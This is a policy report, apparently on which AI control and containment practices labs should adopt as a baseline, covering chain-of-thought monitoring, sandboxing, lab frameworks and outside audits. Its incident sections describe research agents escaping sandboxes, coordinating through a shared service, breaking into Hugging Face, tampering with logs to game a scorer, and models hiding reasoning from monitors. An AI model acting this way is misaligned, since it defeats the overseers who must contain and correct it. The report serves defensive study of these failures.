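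If the reasoning becomes less informative, labs will have to depend more on monitoring actions, which is also getting harder. UK AISI told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, which is the right way to count when testing a control technique. 凤凰网 notes that the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

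UK AISI had expected a decline. Its May report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), described how the conditions that AI oversight depends on could weaken unless someone intervened. The report drew on 25 expert interviews and, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, also looked at audits before deployment and investigations after incidents. Interviews alone would be weak evidence for a forecast about technology, but the December results, which are measurements of actual models, also show a decline. UK AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

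### Proposals to preserve monitorability

The Frontier Model Forum recommends four industry norms. Developers should create and publish monitorability tests, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", prefer designs in which a model must write out long chains of thought, and treat monitorability as an important safety feature when making decisions about a model. Under the last norm, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

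These aims are sensible, and the companies' own association has endorsed them, but they would be weak as rules. The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", a condition that rarely holds when a new design is cheaper or more capable. The Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. A lab could adopt a looped design, explain that the benefits were large, and still claim to have followed the norm.

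Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability scores in each model's system card, along with the methods and limitations, and to use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy the model. If monitorability falls during training, the lab might return to an earlier checkpoint. If it chooses a design without readable reasoning, it should explain why in writing. An inspector could at least check that the scores and the explanation exist.

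*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, treats keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all labs did it, but a lab that does it alone could lose to a rival with a cheaper design. How much coordination is needed depends on how the "monitorability tax", what a developer loses overall by staying monitorable, compares with the benefit to society.

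If readable reasoning added 2% to a lab's costs, a voluntary agreement might hold. If it added 50%, each lab would have a strong reason to leave the agreement, and probably only a law would keep labs using it. Labs in other countries could still use the cheaper design, so governments might also need an international agreement. Delaney and colleagues also outline ways to verify compliance with each kind of arrangement. Since nobody yet knows how much readable reasoning will add to costs, they recommend three steps that would be worthwhile whether the increase is large or small. Developers should publish monitorability results, governments should build the means to verify them, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs in case the current ones disappear.

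A newer proposal is to train models to be monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The paper measures this as mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, if a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, and its reasoning shows which it will do, the reasoning provides one bit of information. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

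The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative: one trained to write shorter reasoning, one trained against a monitor, and one trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The results are promising, but the researchers had degraded the first three models in known ways. The reward also concerns the output that follows the reasoning, so it might do little to expose a motive that affects the model's behaviour only much later.

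*Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that developers should explicitly optimise for monitorable reasoning, contrary to the usual advice to leave the reasoning alone. The simplest remedy, a ban on all training on the reasoning, therefore looks too broad, because it would prohibit the method that repaired those three models. A narrower rule could prohibit penalising a model for admitting misbehaviour, and require a lab that trains the reasoning for any other purpose to measure monitorability before and after.

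### Whether to require monitoring now

The case for requiring monitoring now is that it already catches misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. 凤凰网 reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's agents was still transparent when they tried to alter records of their own work and weaken the company's monitoring. A requirement would also give labs a reason to keep reasoning readable, because unreadable reasoning would make compliance harder. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

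Opponents can reply that the requirement might outlast the conditions that justify it. Labs would keep paying for monitors that caught less each year, and might treat a passed inspection as proof of safety. A rule that assumes models reason in text could also hold back better methods. Korbak and colleagues themselves caution that firm commitments to preserve the current form of reasoning could hinder more effective safety work, such as training that corrects how a model reasons. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are getting safer while getting harder to monitor. If so, a rule based only on monitorability would favour the more readable model over the better-behaved one.

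The usual compromise is to give the rule a monitorability test and an expiry date. An invented version might read:

> Before a lab gives a new frontier model access to its own systems, an outside tester measures what share of planted violations the lab's monitor flags, both when it can read the model's reasoning and when it can't. If the monitor flags less than 90% when it can read the reasoning, the lab must restrict the model's access to its systems until other safeguards compensate for the shortfall. The requirement to read the reasoning lapses after 12 months unless the standard-setter renews it.

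Testing each new model guards against an outdated rule better than a fixed review date does. A standard-setter who adopted this rule in March 2026, relying on OpenAI's finding that models had little control over their reasoning, would not have had to review it until March 2027. By then, Astra and Mythos 5.2 would have been in use for months. A test of each new model could have detected the change when it happened.

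The consequences of failing a test matter just as much. If failure released the lab from the duty to monitor, a lab could save money by building a model whose reasoning is harder to read. Under the invented rule, failure makes the model less useful to the lab, so the lab has a reason to keep the reasoning readable or find a substitute. Similarly, the expiry date should end only the requirement to read the reasoning, and the lab should still have to detect violations by some means.

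This arrangement also reduces the risk of locking in one design. A lab with a looped model could pass if it had another way to catch as many violations, such as reading the model's internal activity. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this substitution in principle. It would prefer written reasoning only until such methods offer similar insight, and in January 2026 it judged that they did not.

The test with planted violations is the weakest part, because models often recognise tests and write less when they detect that a monitor is present. Its result may therefore be misleading in either direction. The tester should also measure what the model can do, including how hard a problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning and how well it can leave things out of that reasoning when told to. Those results would still be accurate only if the model performed as well as it could.

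Small declines are also easy to miss. With 200 planted violations per model, a fall in recall from 95% to 85% would be unlikely to occur by chance, but a fall to 92% could easily be chance. A lab could release three models in a row, each about three points worse than the last, without seeing a clear decline between any model and its predecessor. Testers can detect the cumulative decline by also comparing every model with a fixed reference.

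Nobody has established that 90% is the right pass mark. Korbak and colleagues say that it is unclear how monitorable a model has to be for a given use, and that a monitor's accuracy alone does not determine whether it will prevent harm. A first version of the rule could require labs to run the tests and give the results to an outside body, and set a pass mark only for models that can change the lab's own code or reach the internet. Even 12 months may be too long to keep that mark unchanged, since the rise from six to 40 minutes of mathematics done without written reasoning came with a single model.

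## Which practices limit the harm when a model misbehaves anyway?

Even a good monitor misses some violations, and an agent can do damage before anyone responds to an alert. Labs therefore also use computer security methods to restrict what an agent can reach and how long it can keep working. In a June 2024 post on its research infrastructure, OpenAI described isolating jobs and limiting staff access, mainly to protect its model weights. The same methods now have to work against agents already running on the lab's own computers.

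### How the practices work

Isolating workloads means running each job in its own sandbox, so an agent that breaks something affects only that job. The weak points are whatever the sandboxes share, such as a server that supplies software to all of them. Programs that process a model's output need isolation too, because a harmful file could compromise them. OpenAI began requiring this in August 2026.

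Cutting an agent's live internet access keeps it away from other people's systems and from answers it could copy. But many tasks need software or documents from the web, so the lab has to supply copies or make exceptions, each of which it then has to defend.

An agent should have few permissions, and they should expire. If an agent needs a database for an hour but keeps access for a month, the access lasts about 720 times longer than necessary. Security staff call this kind of lasting access a standing privilege.

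A system outside the sandbox should write the records. Storing them where no agent can alter them is not enough, since an agent might falsify an entry before it is stored.

Labs also need to keep trying to break their own containment, because a sandbox that held last month's model may not hold the next one. And they need to be able to stop a job from outside, without relying on the agent's cooperation or on computers it may have disrupted.

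### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. For many training tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. OpenAI reports that agents got around both restrictions by exploiting an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and that they used this service as a message board.

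An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' heavy use knocked the service out, and the security team repaired and rebuilt it. This happened to erase the messages, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July, the agents were exchanging messages again. Over the following days, they broke into Hugging Face and then took control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

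Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

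The agents were trying to score well on the test. Greenblatt reports that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. This effort was unnecessary because they were trying to satisfy a check they had read about online, which OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include.

At least four safeguards were missing or too weak:

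- The sandboxes shared a service with internet access, so a flaw in one place undermined the isolation of all of them.
- OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests.
- The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers, such as standard instructions to the model and an automatic reviewer of its actions.
- Staff who saw the first signs had no clear rule for whom to tell.

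The missing customer protections may have been the easiest safeguards to add, since OpenAI already had them. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the computers around it during this kind of evaluation. Using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. However, this is OpenAI's own measurement, and the reduction depends partly on the model following instructions, so the sandbox still has to contain a model that ignores them.

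Detection was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in.

OpenAI then halted all research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and restarted each kind of job only after checking it. It removed vulnerable shared services and redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job or service would not by itself give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. The strictest rules applied to Astra and all hacking-related work. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It says the work came at great cost and delayed its research, but gives no figure that a smaller lab could use to plan.

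### UK AISI's own incident

Two weeks after the break-in, a similar incident occurred at UK AISI, which tests models for such behaviour. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a volunteer maintainer refused it. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

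In this case, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack UK AISI's own systems. But the sandbox protected only the institute, because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access to match the resources of a human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' misuse filters.

Live monitoring was missing too. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but this was about three days after the activity began.

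UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately.

Impossible tasks also played a part at OpenAI. Its test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution is therefore a safety measure as well as good test design. OpenAI now also rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping.

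UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. By 1 October it had made them, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its testing. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer network controls limit what agents can contact. Monitoring built for the evaluation can flag or block actions during each run. The institute also redesigned its evaluations to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and added checks that the intended solution works. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the lessons "good" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

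A standard that applied only to labs would have missed this incident, because the lab's model was running on someone else's computers. It would also have missed part of a case at Meta. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says a model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access. Labs could address this by requiring outside testers to follow the labs' own containment rules when using unreleased models.

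### How OpenAI's new safeguards did in September

OpenAI's August measures were put to the test on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted training environment got past the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This was the incident mentioned earlier, in which people saw the alert within minutes but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. Detection had improved a great deal since July, but isolation and shutdown had both failed again.

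OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models while it made repairs. It also decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model involved.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company then moved frontier training and testing to offline environments with several layers of isolation and set its strongest models to attack them. The models still found ways to escape from hardened sandboxes, reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better to learn this from a planned attack than from another company's security team, but the hardened design still had serious flaws when testing began.

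OpenAI replaced the failed shutdown with the central system, which halts a job's output within 35 seconds of an order and is built to keep working when other systems fail. An agent that takes one action every two seconds would take 4,500 actions in two and a half hours, but about 17 in 35 seconds. However, 1,200 such agents would take about 21,000 actions in 35 seconds, so labs still need isolation even if they can stop agents quickly.

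OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to its November account of managing risk. These reviews give an inspector a dated decision to examine. The reviews would not have prevented the July break-in, because the model mainly responsible was still at the research stage.

### What incidents can and can't show

An incident is good evidence that a safeguard was missing or flawed. It is much weaker evidence of how often the replacement will work, because nobody knows how many times agents will try to get around it or how hard they will try.

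A quiet period after new safeguards are added is also weak evidence that they work. Suppose a lab has two serious containment failures in three months, strengthens its safeguards, and then has none for two months. If the new safeguards made no difference and failures happened at random, the lab would still have about a one in four chance of going those two months without a failure.

Provoking attempts and counting how many get through is more informative. By UK AISI's figures, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions, although the runs were not fully independent because some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. At that rate, 100 runs in a simulated copy of the exercise would produce roughly 20 with an attempt. If the new controls stopped all 20, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

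Newer models won't necessarily misbehave less often. In simulations that UK AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute has also published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, which standard-setters could use as a starting point for a shared test.

Someone also has to check that a fix addresses the cause. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to examine this, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation at OpenAI took six days and concentrated on one week of activity.

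### Whether these are the easiest practices to standardise

Security practices have an advantage over alignment techniques because an inspector can check them without knowing why a model behaves as it does. For example, an inspector can check whether a network connection is closed regardless of whether the model believes it is being tested. Auditors already inspect networks, permissions and logs, and government checklists have started to cover AI. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* traces how Australia's Information Security Manual added AI controls in successive editions, including fine-grained permissions, role-based access and limits on resources. The manual covers organisations that use AI, and a lab training a frontier model would need stricter controls.

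The inspector's checks are simple, but each one leaves something out:

| Practice | What an inspector could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Try to reach a planted file in a neighbouring sandbox | A shared service has a flaw that nobody knows about |
| No live internet | Try to contact a test address outside the lab | A permitted connection leads further than the lab intended |
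| Few permissions | List what each agent's account can do and who approved it | An agent gains access that is not on the list |
| Reliable records | Compare a sample with a second record made outside the sandbox | Both records contain the same false entry |
| Boundary testing | See how long each known weakness stayed open | A later model finds a weakness that testers missed |
| Stopping a job | Order a halt without warning and time it | Programs that the agent started elsewhere keep running |

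OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, and it might well have passed an ordinary audit in June. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws, which could not have been on any checklist. These practices are probably the easiest to write down and inspect, but passing an inspection shows only that a lab has closed the known gaps. Closing them is still worth requiring, because monitoring the tests and justifying internet access were known precautions that could each have limited the harm in July.

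### Whether models will outgrow the measures

The main objection is that security measures designed to stop people may not contain models for long. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, thought OpenAI's August measures were "probably enough" for the current generation of agents if the company implemented them well. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes him as saying the key question is how OpenAI will keep pace. The September escape came about a month later, which suggests that implementing the measures well was hard.

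The number of agents is part of the problem. Human intruders usually come in small groups, get tired and may worry about prison. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox each time it tries. If 1,200 agents make ten independent attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the agents can communicate, the others can soon use the first method that works. Keeping agents apart is therefore very useful even when each sandbox looks strong.

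Defenders also have advantages. They choose which systems to connect, can attack their own systems before an agent does, and can use the same models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That would make defense faster and easier to scale, but the lab would then need some assurance about the defending models, which may share the weaknesses of the models they guard against.

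Some measures should also stay effective longer than others. A lab has to keep updating a filter for dangerous connections as agents look for ways past it. If the lab removes the connection altogether, it doesn't have to predict what an agent will try, although it still has to make sure that no other route exists. A standard could favour removal wherever the work allows it, and require new boundary tests for each more capable model instead of once a year. The tester should use a model at least as capable as the one inside the sandbox. Most labs could borrow or buy access to one, but the lab with the most capable model would have to use that same model as the attacker, and it could deliberately miss gaps.

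## How much of this do labs already do?

A company can promise to use a safeguard, say that it already uses one, or let an outsider check how well it works. These are easy to confuse. A lab might promise monitoring that it hasn't built yet, or run a good monitor without promising to keep it. Frontier safety frameworks consist mainly of promises, most of them about misuse by customers. Promises about models that misbehave on their own are rarer and vaguer.

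### Google DeepMind's rule on monitoring reasoning

Google DeepMind appears to have been the first company to name chain-of-thought monitoring in its framework as the response to a particular capability. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), the February 2025 version of the framework added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The company would look for basic instrumental reasoning, such as working out that hiding a mistake would help to achieve a goal. It proposed running an automated monitor on a model's written reasoning once the model could reason well enough to undermine human control without safeguards in place.

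A second level covered models that can reason this way without a monitor noticing. The company had no replacement for monitoring ready for those models. It said only that further safeguards "may be warranted" and that researchers were still developing them.

The rule was also a loose commitment. Google DeepMind wrote that it believed monitoring to be effective but did not promise to run a monitor, and it said its adoption of the framework might depend on what other companies did. Even so, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no other plan to control misaligned models when it looked at seven companies in July 2025. It called Google DeepMind's plan an early sketch without technical details.

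Google DeepMind has since expanded this part of its framework. Version 3.0, which METR compared with other companies' policies in December 2025, has separate capability levels for misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the framework now covers internal deployment. Its reviewers could not tell which body inside the company could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

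### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers models with wide access to sensitive systems and some ability to act covertly. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The argument could rest on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

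For this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, so its firmest promise is to report. That promise has some force because Anthropic also commits either to keep the safeguards a Risk Report describes or to disclose any noteworthy change, such as dropping a monitor.

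Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. These plans draw on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as a set of public goals, not hard commitments.

Anthropic requires itself to get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past this research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also arrange a review, which may be private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress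 and on models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Because the automatic duty to get a review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, the filing may not have triggered it.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with "High" hacking skill. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's examples: an AI monitor, human approval of actions, readable reasoning, and logs that nobody can edit. These would be a reasonable start to a baseline, but OpenAI can choose other safeguards instead.

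OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, sets three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring, and the third if monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. These tiers fit the concern about declining monitorability well. But OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself, and doesn't assign a particular safeguard to any tier. The framework covers released models and, only in some cases, internal ones.

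Both of OpenAI's frameworks predate the monitoring system it described in August 2026, and neither includes that system's 30-minute deadlines. OpenAI therefore does considerably more than its frameworks require. California's law may encourage this gap, because it requires companies to follow their published frameworks and so gives them a reason to promise less than they do.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

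Meta has moved closer to the leading labs. In METR's December comparison, Meta's framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. By July 2026, Meta had added provisions on loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute had raised the company from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows them.

xAI has covered loss of control for longer and sets numerical thresholds, which are easier to check than descriptions. But it introduces them as measures that it "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. An inspector could confirm that a model had exceeded the number and still have no grounds for objecting to its release.

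DeepSeek has not published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to test models throughout their life cycle, including with red-teaming and alignment checks. It has reportedly tested its models for hacking skill and the ability to copy themselves, but it has not disclosed the results. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a template for a fuller framework, with "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

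### How the scorecards compare companies

METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine common elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and seven commit to testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities.

None of the nine elements specifically guards against a misbehaving model. The safeguards for released models, for instance, are meant to stop people from misusing them. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named misalignment or loss of control among the risks they covered, although a few others covered related risks such as models that copy themselves. A baseline built from what most companies had promised by December 2025 would therefore leave out most control techniques.

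*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' commitments on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying commitments competitors have already made. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

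Copying would help less with loss of control, because most companies described research they hoped to do and few described safeguards they would apply. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. They also did their scoring before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies, partly through a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI and DeepSeek failed.

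The grades for "existential safety" were lower. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. This area includes an indicator on internal monitoring and control, but the experts graded only whole areas. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that any of seven companies had put such safeguards into practice. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, still found no credible internal monitoring or control. OpenAI later said it had been running a monitor on its coding agents' sessions since about October, so a search of public documents can miss safeguards already in use.

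In the 2026 index, reviewers acknowledged Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control but judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Their objection that "detection is not prevention" is fair for a monitor that only writes reports, but it applies less to one that can block an action or pause a run. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the changes that OpenAI made after it.

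### What happens to promises over time

The best-known change concerns promises to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic stopped making this promise unconditionally in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field with a model past the research threshold and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

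Other companies have retreated too. In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development. By July 2026, four of the eight (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that others may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

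Anthropic's argument is much stronger for pauses than for most control techniques. A lab that pauses can lose its lead, but a lab's monitor still catches violations even if rival labs have no monitors. The argument also supports a common standard, and Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers.

Many changes attract less attention. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks with what each company had published about its revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. The accounts failed this test for 64% of the material changes, leaving out 30% and mentioning another 34% too vaguely.

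Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the stricter measure, companies did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Nine times, a company replaced a file with different text but kept the same web address or version label.

These figures depend on many small judgements. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked the results by hand. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Some weakening may be justified, such as dropping a test that never worked.

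Labs can easily show every change to their policies by publishing a redline, a marked-up copy that shows each edit. Anthropic has published one with each revision of its policy since version 2.2. Zhu found five material changes in one of these revisions, and the redline showed all of them. Anthropic's written summaries either omitted two of the changes or described them too vaguely. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

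There is less evidence on whether companies keep the promises they leave unchanged. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an August 2025 study that found compliance varied significantly among 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House.

### What companies say they do, and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers practices that its framework mostly leaves open. It has sections on monitoring of internal use, tests of those monitors, sandboxes for training and evaluation, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can block an action. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had gone unnoticed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Such frankness is useful, but these are the company's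 own judgements.

Anthropic also grades its own progress on the Roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company met a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty participants. For this goal, Anthropic had at least set the comparison in advance.

The broadest outside check so far is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

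METR also found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. This supports monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions, although a person's notes are only a rough stand-in for a chain of thought.

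Even an outside assessment can depend partly on what a company says. METR relied in part on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible when it judged whether that reasoning was informative. OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its internal monitoring. Rein and Kaufman did so, but they studied the system OpenAI had before August.

The terms of access also matter. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms on which several outside evaluators tested an OpenAI model. Some who tested it after release could publish freely. Those who tested it earlier needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI had the final say on what appeared in the system card. They also finished after OpenAI had begun using the model widely within the company, too late to inform the decision to do so.

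The table compares the six companies. Its last column covers only outside work on monitoring and control.

| Company | What it promises | What it says it does | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports; disclosure if safeguards change | Monitors internal use, sandboxes models, reviews code changes | METR tested its monitors from inside |
| OpenAI | Safeguards of its choice before large-scale internal use of models with "High" hacking skill | Monitors training, tests and internal use of its strongest models; can halt output within 35 seconds | Outside researchers reviewed the monitoring it had before August |
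| Google DeepMind | Separate capability levels for misalignment; reasoning monitor proposed in 2025 | Has not deliberately trained reasoning to look legible | Included in METR's risk report |
| Meta | Loss-of-control provisions added in 2026 | Has not deliberately trained reasoning to look legible | Included in METR's risk report |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds without a fixed response | Little public detail | Not in METR's risk report |
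| DeepSeek | Industry pledge to test models and check alignment | Has reportedly run tests, results undisclosed | Not in METR's risk report |

### Which practices are common

Nearly all companies with frameworks have safeguards against misuse and protect their model weights. Testing for dangerous capabilities is also common. On control, the leading labs have moved towards monitoring their own agents, but they differ in how much they monitor and what happens after an alert.

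Several of the more demanding practices exist at only one or two labs. Anthropic is unusual in publishing regular risk reports that cover some unreleased models. OpenAI has set public deadlines for responding to an alert and built a central system for stopping jobs. Both have let outsiders work inside the company to test or review their monitors. Other large labs would find it hard to call these practices impossible, since a large lab already follows each one, though a smaller lab might reasonably object to the cost.

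Public documents don't show how well most safeguards work. None of the six companies' frameworks gives a recall or false-alarm rate for the monitors the company runs on its own models. Outsiders also can't tell from a framework whether a sandbox would contain a model, or whether a reward system is training a model to leave things out of its reasoning. It is hard to establish whether xAI and DeepSeek do any internal monitoring at all. A lab could answer many of these questions without revealing sensitive details by letting an outside tester take the measurements and publish the results.

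## How can one decide which practices count as the baseline?

Some safeguards are common but poorly tested, while others look valuable but exist at only one or two labs. To choose among them, a standard-setter needs criteria and evidence of how well each safeguard meets them.

### Six tests and where they conflict

At least six tests seem relevant:

- Measured effect: how much less misbehaviour or harm there is when a lab uses the practice.
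- Repetition across labs: whether other labs or outside researchers have found the same effect on other models.
- Cost, in computing, staff time and delay.
- Side effects, such as blocking harmless work or giving a lab false confidence.
- Durability: whether the practice will still work on more capable models.
- Checkability: whether an outsider can find out if a lab complies.

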